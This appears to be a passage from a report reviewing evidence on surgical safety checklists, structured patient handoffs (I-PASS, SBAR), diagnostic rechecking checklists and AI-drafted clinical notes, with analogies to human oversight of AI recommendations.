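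The trial covered only five departments, all of which also received an educational programme. Even so, it is stronger evidence than the earlier studies that a well-supported checklist can reduce complications in hospitals in a rich country. It does not show that an order to use a checklist has the same effect.

### What a tick records

Researchers who watched or listened to operations found that surgical teams often completed the form without completing the checks, much as observers of emergency doctors had found notes describing examinations that nobody performed. Levy, Senter, Hawkins and colleagues (*Implementing a surgical checklist*, 2012) found poor adherence to individual checklist items at a children's hospital, which they attributed to how the hospital had introduced the checklist. In a study by Singer, Molina, Li and colleagues (*Relationship between operating room teamwork contextual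 factors and safety checklist*, 2016), trained observers rated surgical teams and found that they carried out the checklist as intended in only 3% of cases.

*Is the Surgical Safety Checklist successfully conducted?* (2013), a study from Geneva, describes observations of 80 Time Outs and 81 Sign Outs. Observers counted an item as "confirmed" if one team member stated it and as "validated" if another then agreed. Teams held the pauses 99% of the time, but they validated every item in only 13% of Time Outs and 3% of Sign Outs.

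At the Time Out, someone confirmed each item in at least 72% of cases, so the main gap was the lack of a response from a second person. In the kidney example, the surgeon says "right kidney" and nobody answers. This response, called validation, is the step closest to oversight, but a record that the pause took place doesn't show whether anyone validated the items. The Geneva figures may even overstate how much checking took place, since a nurse who agreed without looking at the consent form would still have validated the item.

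Using a printed checklist at the Sign Out made a small difference. Teams that used one validated almost all the items in 20% of operations, while teams working from memory never did.

Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes an audit at an American hospital that had reported 97.6% compliance with the checklist. Audio recordings showed that teams had carried it out precisely in only 73.6% of operations, though a team that skipped one phrase may still have checked everything that mattered. Leape cited a wider gap in Britain, where an observational study found 55% compliance with the checks before surgery and 9% with those after it.

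Healthy Debate's *Safe surgery checklists* reports that Alberta hospitals said they used the checklist in nearly all operations, but observers who audited its use found that teams had completed it properly in 41%. Suppose staff had marked 99 of every 100 forms as complete, including all 41 for which the team did the checks properly. A manager who picked a form marked complete would have a 41.4% chance (41 in 99) of picking an operation with proper checks, compared with 41% if the manager picked any operation at random.

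When nearly every form is marked complete, completion records are almost useless as evidence of oversight. They don't show which teams did the checks or which patients were at risk. This also complicates research, because a study that finds no benefit with 98% reported use may have tested the checklist itself or only the effect of filling in the form.

### What to require

Leape thought health authorities should wait before requiring surgical checklists. He argued that regulation works best once a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm, and that checklists had not reached that point. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said the checklist's real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes training, data and support from managers. He thought a state that wanted to introduce the checklist properly should ask its legislature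 for $10 million.

A province-wide policy can lead to better use of the checklist, as it did in Alberta. Surgeons led the introduction there, and after the poor audit the health authority sent observers back every month and gave each hospital its results. By 2014, audited compliance exceeded 90%. Video with immediate feedback had a similar effect at another centre, where pass rates reached 91% for the Sign In, 95% for the Time Out and 84% for the Sign Out, according to PSNet. Both places observed teams instead of relying on the form, although people who know they are being observed may check more carefully than usual.

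Alberta's auditors also recorded "good catches", occasions when the checklist revealed something that staff had missed, such as an allergy. Counting good catches comes closer to measuring what oversight is for than any compliance rate does. But the count can't be turned into a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors the teams failed to catch. Researchers could measure the detection rate in simulated operations by putting the wrong side of the body on the operating list and counting how many teams noticed.

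The evidence on harm in Alberta is encouraging but informal. Healthy Debate reports that surgeons in the Calgary area had operated on the wrong site four times a year for three years running. John Kortbeek, the area's head of surgery, said there had been no wrong-site surgery since the checklist was introduced in 2011. A drop that large is unlikely to be luck, but the hospitals may well have taken other precautions too after so many mistakes.

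Recent evaluations still often measure how completely staff fill in the checklist. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* reviewed 1,437 checklists from April 2024 to May 2025 at a hospital in Split, Croatia. Average completeness rose from 78.3% to 94.7% after an audit, meetings with department heads, and a letter from the director stressing that the checklist was mandatory. The section naming the staff went from 70.7% complete to 100%. Staff may have checked more carefully, or they may only have filled in more boxes.

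Incomplete forms can be more informative than complete ones. A 2025 audit at a Sudanese hospital, *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, found that staff had recorded team introductions in only 22 of 101 operations before a programme of teaching and feedback. The blanks showed managers a specific weakness in communication. If the hospital had simply ordered staff to fill in every box, they could have done so without introducing themselves.

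## Structured patient handoffs

A handoff transfers information about a patient, and responsibility for the patient, from one health professional to another. Hospitals need one at every change of shift. Teams in the Geneva operating rooms left out the second person's reply more often than any other part of the checklist. I-PASS, a widely studied handoff format, requires that kind of reply.

A doctor receiving a handoff is in a similar position to someone overseeing an AI system. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* notes that the night doctor takes over more patients than a day doctor has, most of them unfamiliar, and with less supervision. *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes a Canadian hospital where one doctor covered more than 100 patients overnight. One doctor can't repeat the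 day's work for that many patients, so the night doctor has to act on other doctors' summaries and decide when to doubt them. Unlike most people overseeing AI, though, the night doctor can usually question whoever wrote the summary.

### The five steps of I-PASS

The paediatricians Amy Starmer and Christopher Landrigan created the I-PASS programme. According to Harvard Medical School, they had noticed that trainee doctors learned set formats for taking a patient's history and presenting a case, but rarely used one at shift changes. Each letter of the name stands for a step in the handoff, and the table shows the steps for an invented patient, a 71-year-old woman with pneumonia.

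| Step | What the doctors say |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | She is a "watcher", stable for now but at risk of getting worse. |
| Patient summary | Admitted yesterday with pneumonia. On doxycycline and oxygen, and breathing more easily since this morning. Potassium was low at noon, and she has had a supplement. |
| Action list | Recheck potassium at 10 pm. |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | If her oxygen saturation falls below 90%, order a chest X-ray and start piperacillin-tazobactam, a stronger antibiotic. |
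| Synthesis by receiver | The night doctor restates the case: pneumonia, improving but worth watching; recheck potassium at midnight; X-ray and piperacillin-tazobactam if her oxygen falls below 90%. |

The day doctor hears "midnight" and corrects it to 10 pm. Without the last step, neither doctor would have known about the misunderstanding.

In *I-PASS handover system*, an editorial in favour of the format, Shahian notes that ordinary handoffs often include the first three steps but have not traditionally included the last two. Pilots, soldiers and nuclear plant operators routinely repeat critical messages back to the sender, but this is uncommon in medicine except when someone takes an order by telephone.

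The synthesis is unusual among the required fields in this report's medical examples because the person receiving the handoff has to supply it. A radiologist can complete a template even if nobody reads it, but I-PASS is incomplete until the night doctor has listened to at least some of the day doctor's handoff and summarized it.

### What a read-back can catch

The plan also includes piperacillin, which is a penicillin, and the patient is allergic to penicillin. The synthesis did not expose this mistake because the night doctor repeated the plan accurately, so the day doctor had nothing to correct. Both doctors now accept a plan that could seriously harm her.

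A read-back compares what the receiver understood with what the sender meant. To catch the allergy, the night doctor would have to compare the plan with something else, such as the allergy record. The summary contains a clue, because doctors often give doxycycline to patients with pneumonia who can't take penicillin. Restating the case might lead the night doctor to wonder why the patient was on it, but a doctor can also repeat the words without thinking about them.

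Studies of I-PASS provide little evidence on how often receivers catch a sender's mistakes. Jorro-Barón, Suarez-Anzorena and colleagues (2020) came fairly close to measuring this in *Implementing a program to improve handoffs and reduce adverse events*. Their observers at Argentine hospitals rated whether senders passed on wrong information and whether receivers' questions were relevant to the patient's condition. Both ratings improved after training. However, the researchers did not report how many of the wrong statements receivers challenged, so a detection rate cannot be calculated.

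The results don't even show the misunderstandings that a read-back exposes. Observers counted the synthesis as done if the receiver repeated everything correctly, or most of it with a small correction. A handoff in which the day doctor corrected "midnight" to "10 pm" would therefore score the same as one with no misunderstanding. Recording corrections separately would show how often the step was useful.

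The studies show that doctors seldom restate a case unless trained to. In the Argentine units, receivers did so in 1.3% of observed handoffs before the programme and 87.6% afterwards. A later American project found a good-quality restatement, or synthesis, in 31.4% of handoffs before training and 83.1% after it. Jorro-Barón and colleagues describe the synthesis as the hardest step for clinicians. They also cite evidence that trainee doctors hand over differently when someone is watching, so the step may be less common in unobserved handoffs.

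### Nine hospitals before and after

The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014) recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then recorded errors for another six. They matched the two recording periods by time of year, which matters because trainee doctors gain experience as the year goes on.

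A research nurse at each hospital searched patients' records, incident reports and reports from staff for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each case without knowing which period it came from. An "error" was a preventable failure in care, whether or not it hurt anyone, and a "preventable adverse event" was harm caused by an error. The table gives rates per 100 admissions.

| | Before | After |
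|---|---|---|
| Admissions reviewed | 5,516 | 5,224 |
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable adverse events | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Nonpreventable adverse events | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Diagnostic errors | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Other errors and errors of several kinds | 4.3 | 2.0 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events by 30%. The rate of nonpreventable events, such as an unforeseeable drug reaction, hardly changed. This is a rough check on other explanations, because nonpreventable events should also have fallen if patients had been healthier in the second period or if the nurses had searched less thoroughly.

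The benefit varied by type of error. Medication errors made up about half of the total, and the small drop in their rate could be due to chance. A plan to give penicillin to an allergic patient would count as one of these errors. The mixed category in the last row accounted for about 40% of the overall fall, more than any other category, so it is hard to tell what the doctors were doing better.

The hospitals also had very different results.

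| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions, before | After | Statistically significant fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | Yes |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | Yes |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | Yes |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | No |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | Yes |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | No |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | No |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | Yes |

Hospitals 1 and 3 began with by far the highest rates and had two of the largest drops. In the other seven combined, errors fell from 17.3 to 15.1 per 100 admissions, or about 13%. Unusually high rates tend to come down on their own, so 13% may be closer to what a typical hospital could expect, although I-PASS may also help most where there are more errors to prevent.

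Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not clearly fall at three of them. Starmer and colleagues could not explain the difference, but they suggest that some hospitals may have recorded errors differently or introduced the programme less consistently, or that the study may have been too small to detect an improvement at every site.

### A format that comes in a bundle

These results cannot show that the format itself prevented the errors, because doctors received the five steps together with a two-hour workshop on teamwork and communication, an hour of role-play and a computer course. Senior doctors learned to observe handoffs and give feedback. The hospitals also put up posters and ran a campaign to change habits. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which parts mattered most.

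The posters alone probably did little, but observation and feedback could have made a large difference. As with the surgical checklist, a hospital that adopted only the format might not get the same results. The I-PASS study, unlike the Leeds studies of abdominal pain, had no group that used the format without the rest of the bundle.

Like the first study of the surgical checklist, this one compared each hospital only with its own past, although the hospitals started in three waves. The research nurses knew whether the programme had started, and may have searched less hard for errors once it had. However, the rate of nonpreventable events stayed steady, which counts against this.

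A larger follow-up, which covered 32 hospitals between 2015 and 2017, including adult wards and non-university hospitals, had the same weaknesses and relied on less solid evidence. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), major harmful events related to handoffs fell by 47%, from 1.7 to 0.9 per doctor per year. Minor ones fell by almost the same proportion, from 17.5 to 9.3.

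Those figures come from surveys in which trainee doctors reported events at the end of a rotation. Only 58.6% of the surveys were returned, and the doctors knew whether they had been through the programme. Doctors who have just learned a new way to hand over patients may be less inclined to blame the handoff when something goes wrong. Training could also make doctors notice more handoff problems, in which case the true fall would be larger. Nobody checked the reports against patients' records, so it's unclear whether either effect distorted the figures.

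The follow-up does show that hospitals can introduce the format widely with less outside support. The share of spoken handoffs with all five elements rose from 20% to 66%. About a third lacked at least one element despite coaching and monthly reviews of the results.

### Trials with a control group

Two trials introduced structured handoffs to intensive care units in random order, the stepped-wedge design that Norwegian researchers used to test the surgical checklist. *Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and Albirair, 2018) covered eight units in two hospital systems. Jorro-Barón and colleagues tested a Spanish version of I-PASS in six Argentine children's units. Tam and colleagues randomly assigned 18 teams on ordinary wards, nine to a structured handoff programme and nine to carry on as before.

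| | Eight intensive care units | Six Argentine children's units | 18 Canadian ward teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in handoffs | Handoffs that left clinicians feeling unprepared: 10.2% without the programme, 7.2% with it | Receiver restated the case: 1.3% without, 87.6% with | Patients handed over per 1,000 patient-nights: 47 without, 63 with |
| Effect on patients | No change in length of stay, time on a ventilator or need for a second breathing tube | Preventable adverse events per 1,000 patient-days: 60.4 without, 60.4 with | Patients with medical errors: 4.1% without, 4.8% with |

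In all three trials the handoffs improved by the researchers' measure, but patients did no better.

The Argentine result is the hardest to reconcile with the study of nine hospitals. The ratio of the two rates of preventable harm was 1.0, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.34, so the data fit anything from a 26% fall to a 34% rise. That range just excludes the 30% fall that Starmer and colleagues found. The units also had plenty of room to improve, since almost nobody restated a case beforehand.

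I-PASS may have made little difference in the Argentine units because much of the preventable harm there had little to do with handoffs. Infections caught in hospital were the largest category, and they did not fall in the nine-hospital study either. Some of the units had also used I-PASS for only four months by the end of the trial. Shahian argues instead that intensive care staff are already so careful that a better handoff adds little. This seems less convincing, because the units still recorded about one preventable adverse event for every 17 days of patient care.

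The Canadian trial is weaker evidence against structured handoffs. Tam and colleagues found only 20 errors, too few to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. They also looked for errors only among patients whom doctors had handed over. The programme mainly led doctors to hand over more patients, so the comparison would miss any protection it gave to patients whom the day team would otherwise have forgotten to mention.

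*Physician inpatient handoffs* (Allen-Dicker, Kerwin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 42 studies of attempts to improve handoffs between hospital doctors. Adverse events fell significantly in three of the 16 studies that measured them, and none of those three was randomised. Two of the three combined a template with training and a change in how the hospital organised handoffs, compared with two of the other 13. The reviewers take this as a hint that combinations work better.

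One small trial in the review comes closer to isolating the effect of the form. In 1996, Lee and colleagues randomly assigned trainee doctors to use a standardised handoff card or their usual method. The night doctors rated 5.8% of handoffs as poor with the card and 14.9% without it. But these ratings measured doctors' opinions of the handoffs, so a night doctor who didn't know about the allergy could have rated the invented handoff as excellent.

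In a 2017 trial by Clanton and colleagues, trainee surgeons who gave formal handoffs took 20.6 minutes, compared with 6.7 for those who gave short, focused ones. Adverse events were slightly less common with formal handoffs (15.9 per 100 admissions, compared with 17.5), but the difference could be due to chance. Patients in the formal group went home about nine hours sooner on average, so the extra time may have had some benefit.

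Shahian nevertheless calls the evidence for I-PASS "overwhelming" and argues that randomised trials are a poor way to study complex changes in how people work. Other safety projects can blur a trial's results, and hospitals waiting their turn may start improving early, but these problems affect before-and-after studies at least as much. Shahian also accepts that the clear reductions in harm come from studies by I-PASS's developers. Starmer and Landrigan own shares in a company, founded in 2016, that helps hospitals introduce it. This makes the lack of independent confirmation more important, though it doesn't make their results wrong.

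### SBAR and recommendations by telephone

SBAR is a shorter format that nurses often use to call a doctor. The letters stand for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. Suppose the patient with pneumonia gets worse at 2 am and her nurse telephones the night doctor:

| Step | What the nurse says |
|---|---|
| Situation | Her oxygen saturation has dropped to 87%. |
| Background | Aged 71, admitted with pneumonia, on doxycycline. |
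| Assessment | The pneumonia seems to be getting worse. |
| Recommendation | Start piperacillin-tazobactam, as the day team planned. |

This resembles overseeing an AI, since the doctor has to accept or reject a recommendation based on a short report. The mistaken plan now looks better supported than it is, like an error copied from note to note. SBAR does not require the doctor to restate anything. Its four headings alone do not expose the mistake, but a local version with a line for allergies under "background" could.

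Systematic reviews of SBAR have found only low-certainty evidence that it makes patients safer. Many of the clearest improvements in communication came from classroom exercises, where people follow the format more faithfully than they do on a ward. Patients' outcomes tended to improve only where hospitals introduced SBAR as part of a much larger programme, which might also include teams that respond to early signs of deterioration. Here too, it is hard to separate the effect of the format from that of the rest of the programme.

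### The patient who does not fit the format

Some handoff researchers object that a standard format can lead doctors to leave out whatever is unusual about a patient. Suppose the woman's daughter mentioned that, during her mother's last pneumonia, her mother became confused several hours before her oxygen fell. This may be the most useful thing the night doctor could know. It would fit under situation awareness in I-PASS, but no step specifically requires it, and a tired day doctor who has covered all five letters may think the handoff is finished. Without a format, the same doctor might have begun with the daughter's story because it was the most memorable part of the day.

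The founders of I-PASS say hospitals should keep the five steps and adapt their contents. In an example from Harvard Medical School, the patient summary contains different items for intensive care nurses and orthopaedic surgeons. Adapting the contents accounts for differences between specialties and probably makes staff more willing to use the format. It helps less with a detail that matters for only one patient, because no designer could have put it on a list. For such details, I-PASS depends on the sender's judgement and the receiver's questions.

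The main studies were not designed to detect this kind of loss, because researchers checked only whether doctors mentioned the items on a list. In the nine-hospital study, doctors covered more of those items after training but still spent about two and a half minutes on each patient. They may have become more concise or left out something that was not on the list. In the Argentine units, by contrast, the time per patient rose from 6.0 to 7.3 minutes.

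*So many ways to be wrong* separately measured the completeness and accuracy of handoffs from the operating room to intensive care, and both improved after staff began using a structured format. This suggests that senders did not fill the extra fields with guesses. To test the objection directly, researchers could give senders an invented patient with one odd but important detail and check whether that detail reaches the receiver as often with the format as without it.

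### Handoffs written by software

Software can now prepare part of the handoff. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients*, published in 2026, evaluated a system that extracts information from children's electronic records and combines it with an early warning score. Handoffs were faster and contained fewer errors after the hospital introduced it, and observers recorded fewer nursing adverse events. But the study was not randomised, and it compared two separate time periods. The new system also changed the format, the warning score and the source of the information at once.

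In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the records of 1,600 patients to test AI-written notes for moving patients from the emergency department to a ward. On a five-point scale, the AI's notes scored 4.04 for usefulness and 4.06 for safety, while physicians' notes scored 4.36 and 4.50. The researchers found no critical safety risks in the AI's notes. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may well have closed.

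But those ratings don't measure what the receiving doctor does with the note. An AI-written handoff could also weaken the synthesis step. When the night doctor says "midnight", the day doctor knows the plan and can correct it. If the day doctor has only skimmed an AI's draft, the two may end up checking each other's memory of a document that neither has compared with the patient's record.

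## Checklists for rechecking a diagnosis

Some medical checklists are meant for use after a doctor has reached a diagnosis. The doctor goes through the list, then keeps or changes the diagnosis. This is the closest medical equivalent to reviewing an AI's recommendation, because someone has to decide whether an existing conclusion is right. The main difference is that these doctors are usually checking their own conclusions rather than a machine's.

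Experiments on these checklists can measure error-catching fairly directly because researchers know the right answer and see the doctor's diagnosis before and after the check. They can count how many wrong diagnoses the doctor corrected and how many right ones the doctor changed to wrong ones.

### Checking the findings or checking the reasoning

A content checklist lists findings to recheck or diseases that are easy to miss. A reasoning checklist has questions about the doctor's thinking and is the same for every patient. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026) describes one example, TWED, which prompts doctors to consider threats to the patient, what else the problem could be, the evidence, and "dispositional factors" that may be swaying them. *Checklists to reduce diagnostic errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) suggested a general reasoning checklist and two more specific checklists, one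 of diagnoses to consider and one of common pitfalls.

For the patient on ramipril whose doctor blamed a dry cough on a viral infection, a content checklist might ask about drugs that cause coughs, which would direct the doctor to the error. A reasoning checklist might ask "What else can it be?", which applies to any complaint but helps only if the doctor can think of the answer.

AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, contrasts diagnostic checklists with surgical ones. A surgical team that marks the wrong limb had the right plan but carried it out wrong, and a list of steps can easily prevent that. A wrong diagnosis more often comes from a faulty plan, sometimes because the doctor lacked knowledge. In that case, a doctor who uses the checklist question "What else can it be?" has to re-evaluate the work without any hint of what might be missing.

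### A second look at an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013) asked 15 cardiology fellows, each with 8 to 11 years' experience of reading ECGs, to interpret 12 difficult ones. The fellows then saw all 12 again and checked their interpretations, using a content checklist for six of the ECGs and no checklist for the other six. The checklist covered the heart rate, the rhythm, enlarged chambers, signs of poor blood supply and the timing of each beat.

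One ECG can show several conditions, so the researchers counted every missed diagnosis and every incorrect one as an error.

| | Without a checklist | With a checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations checked | 89 | 89 |
| Errors before the check | 148 | 134 |
| Errors after the check | 145 | 108 |
| Interpretations that improved | 8 | 19 |
| Interpretations that got worse | 7 | 4 |
| Average time for the check, seconds | 35 | 63 |

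Without the checklist, rechecking barely helped, because the fellows worsened nearly as many interpretations as they improved. With it, they removed 19% of their errors, but the check took nearly twice as long.

The fellows always checked without the list first, so practice may explain some of the difference. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015) addressed this by randomising the order. Sixteen cardiology residents checked six ECGs with a checklist and six after being told only to check their interpretation. They corrected an average of 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 without it.

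The researchers also tracked the residents' eye movements. With the checklist, residents spent 32 seconds on each check instead of 21, and looked at 65% of the tracing's 12 leads (recordings of the heart from different positions) instead of 55%. The checklist thus led them to recheck parts of the evidence that they would otherwise have skipped. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time alone could explain the benefit. If so, the extra time was worthwhile, since each additional correction took only about 50 seconds of it.

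### When the evidence is out of reach

The same group had already tested whether a checklist works when doctors rely on their memory of the examination. Sibbald and colleagues summarise that experiment in their eye-tracking paper. In it, 191 trainee doctors examined a simulator that reproduces the signs of heart disease, gave a diagnosis, and then went through a checklist. Only a randomly chosen half could examine the simulator again while using the checklist.

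| | Could re-examine | Could not re-examine |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong diagnosis to the right one | 10 | 2 |
| Changed the right diagnosis to a wrong one | 1 | 2 |

Only the trainees who could return to the simulator benefited from the checklist. Before using it, 88 of the 191 trainees had the right diagnosis. If the two halves of the group were equally accurate at that point, those who could return corrected about 20% of their wrong diagnoses and changed about 2% of their right ones to wrong ones, for a d' of roughly 1. Those who could not return changed about 4% of each, for a d' of roughly 0, so their changes were no better than guesses. These values are imprecise because only 15 trainees changed between right and wrong, but the difference between the two halves was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

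Trainees who could re-examine became slightly more confident after using the checklist, and those who could not became slightly less confident, so the checklist did not produce false assurance here.

The experiment had no group that re-examined the simulator without a checklist, so the second examination alone might have produced the whole gain. The ECG studies make this less likely, because doctors in those studies looked again without a checklist and corrected almost nothing. Together, the experiments suggest that people correct few errors unless they have both a prompt to check and access to the evidence.

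This matters when designing reports for overseers. Suppose the nitrofurantoin template included the question "Is the kidney result recent?" An overseer who has only the report can see that the test dates from March and become suspicious, but can't learn that kidney function has since fallen to 22. The overseer might then reject the drug, or might decide that a patient with normal results in March is probably fine. An overseer with the laboratory system open could settle the question in a few seconds.

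### Lists of possible diagnoses

Some content checklists name diseases instead of findings. Ely later tested them in a small randomised trial at the University of Iowa, with 14 physicians and 100 patients. Seven physicians examined each patient as usual, stated a diagnosis and then read aloud a card of possible causes for the patient's main symptom. The cards listed 22 diagnoses on average and took 80 seconds to read. The other seven worked without cards. A month later, the researchers used medical records and telephone calls to find out which diagnoses were wrong.

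The average error rate was 11.2% for physicians with cards and 17.8% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Rechecking can't explain much of the difference, because only one physician corrected a diagnosis after reading a card. That physician had blamed a patient's swollen legs on kidney failure, but saw medication on the card's list and stopped two drugs, and the swelling went away. No physician abandoned a correct diagnosis.

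The cards raised the average number of diagnoses physicians considered from 4.3 to 6.5, but the longer list rarely changed their conclusion. The physicians may also have thought harder from the start because they knew they would read a card later, which would lower their error rate without any correction at the end. The trial was a pilot, and the researchers calculated that a proper test would need 230 patients in each group.

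A checklist can't include every disease. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested what happens when the correct diagnosis is missing from the list. Ninety medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students worked without help, and some had to write down and rank the diagnoses they were considering. Others did the same with a list of 17 diagnoses, which contained the correct one for only three of the six patients. These students had the list from the start, so they weren't rechecking a diagnosis, but the result is relevant to any checklist of diseases.

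| | No help | Own list of diagnoses | List without the right diagnosis | List with the right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 49% | 53% | 43% | 75% |
| Average confidence (10 to 100) | 59 | 65 | 68 | 73 |
| Minutes per patient | 2:59 | 3:28 | 4:20 | 3:52 |

The drop from 49% to 43% could be due to chance. But students with an incomplete list were significantly more confident than students without help, and no more accurate. This false assurance arose even though Kämmer and colleagues had warned the students that the list might not contain the answer. Students with lists did not order more tests or more relevant ones, so their extra confidence did not come from extra evidence.

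If the percentages are accurate, a list would raise average accuracy as long as it included the right diagnosis for more than about a fifth of patients, which most sensible lists would. The patients at risk are those whose disease isn't on the list, because using it may make their doctors more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

### Questions about one's own reasoning

Reasoning checklists don't list diseases, so they avoid the problem of leaving out the correct one, but the evidence that they work is weaker. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested one called SLOW, which prompts doctors to consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students solved ten online cases designed to mislead them. Half had to complete the checklist on screen before they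 could continue, which made it a hard stop.

Participants with the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. Yet in separate interviews, doctors who tried the tool liked it and thought it made them more careful. Total time was about the same in both groups, so O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether participants simply clicked through the questions. About three-quarters of the people who began the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 76. Even so, the confidence interval excludes the improvement of one case in ten that the researchers had hoped for.

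Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, with 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology fellows. One checklist warned about biases in reasoning, and the other prompted doctors to recall what they knew about ECGs. Neither reduced errors overall, although they may have helped the first-year residents. The bias checklist did not help even with cases designed to trigger bias. The lack of an overall effect also counts against content checklists and makes the earlier ECG findings less secure.

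Structured reflection requires more from the doctor. In Mamede and Schmidt's version, the doctor assumes the diagnosis is correct, then looks for expected findings that are missing and for findings that suggest something else. In the cough case, this would lead the doctor to the absence of a cold or fever and to the ramipril, both already in the note, but it could not have supplied the missing October kidney result.

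*Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, a review by Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), found that guided reflection consistently helped. It reached the same conclusion about "cognitive forcing", the family of methods that includes SLOW, so the later trial is a reason for caution. The size of reflection's benefit is also unclear. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports odds ratios of 2.03 for second-year residents and 2.31 for first-year residents, which would mean that reflection roughly doubled their odds of being right. But the confidence intervals extend equally far above and below each figure, which is unusual for odds ratios, so the figures may be average test scores instead.

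Sibbald and colleagues suggest using a content checklist for tasks with a known set of important findings, such as reading an ECG or a chest X-ray, and reflection for open-ended problems such as general fatigue, where nobody can list the relevant findings beforehand.

### A small average benefit

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 controlled experiments on checklists, reflection and similar tools, with 2,732 participants. After the reviewers removed three experiments that included training with the tool, the average effect was a Hedges' g of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within a group. On a simple model, a g of 0.20 means doctors who would get 50% of diagnoses right without the tool get about 58% right with it.

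The reviewers call this benefit small but clinically important, which seems fair for something that takes a minute or two. They found no factor that increased the benefit.

Many researchers expect novices to gain more from checklists than experts. In Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer's *Finding and fixing mistakes* (2014), 44 people checked ten ECGs each with a checklist. Medical students corrected 8.0% of their errors, residents 5.2% and cardiology fellows 3.0%. Students spent 80 seconds on each check and fellows spent 20. The differences in errors corrected could be due to chance, and nobody checked without the list. The fellows had as much experience as the participants who removed 19% of their errors in the 2013 study, so results from such small groups vary widely.

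A doctor who doesn't know what an abnormality looks like may gain nothing from a reminder to look for it. In *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 31 Spanish paediatricians to read ten children's ECGs with or without a checklist of signs that warn of sudden cardiac death. The checklist group used it during their first reading, unlike the doctors in the rechecking studies. They detected 72.5% of the dangerous ECGs and the other group 79.2%, with false alarm rates of 17% and 20%. Neither difference was significant, and d' works out at about 1.6 for both groups. Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist can't make up for a lack of specialist knowledge.

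AHRQ notes that checklists seem to help more in complex cases, though the evidence is mixed. A hospital can't easily limit checklists to complex cases, because a doctor who has missed something may believe the case is simple.

### When the diagnosis comes from an AI

Trials that give clinicians a checklist while they review an AI's diagnosis are hard to find, even among studies from 2025 and 2026. The closest match, *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), compared students who used ChatGPT freely with students who also had to reflect on its advice. Students who reflected accepted 39.7% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for those who used it freely. Both groups often followed correct advice, so reflection does not seem to have made students reject everything.

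Clinicians could also improve a lot at catching AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rates were 82% and 46%.

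Having the mammogram in front of them was not enough to protect those radiologists from error. A checklist of features to recheck might have helped, as it did with the ECGs. But the doctors who rechecked ECGs had already made their own diagnosis, whereas the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion while still forming an opinion.

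## Clinical notes and messages drafted by AI

An ambient scribe is software that records a medical visit and drafts the note. At one American hospital network, 56% of physicians used a scribe within a month of getting access, and nearly all did within 14 months, according to Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin's *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare* (2026). The scribe fills in the template, and the physician now oversees the drafting and still has to sign the note.

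### From conversation to signed note

The network uses a scribe called Abridge. The physician records the conversation on a phone or laptop, and speech recognition software transcribes it. A language model then writes a note with standard headings for history of present illness, physical exam, and assessment and plan. The model also draws on earlier notes and recorded diagnoses, so it can carry an old mistake into a new note, much as copy-forward does.

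The physician reads the draft beside the transcript and can highlight any passage to see the part of the conversation it came from. The physician then edits and signs the draft. The network keeps transcripts and recordings for only 30 days, so after that no one can check the note against them.

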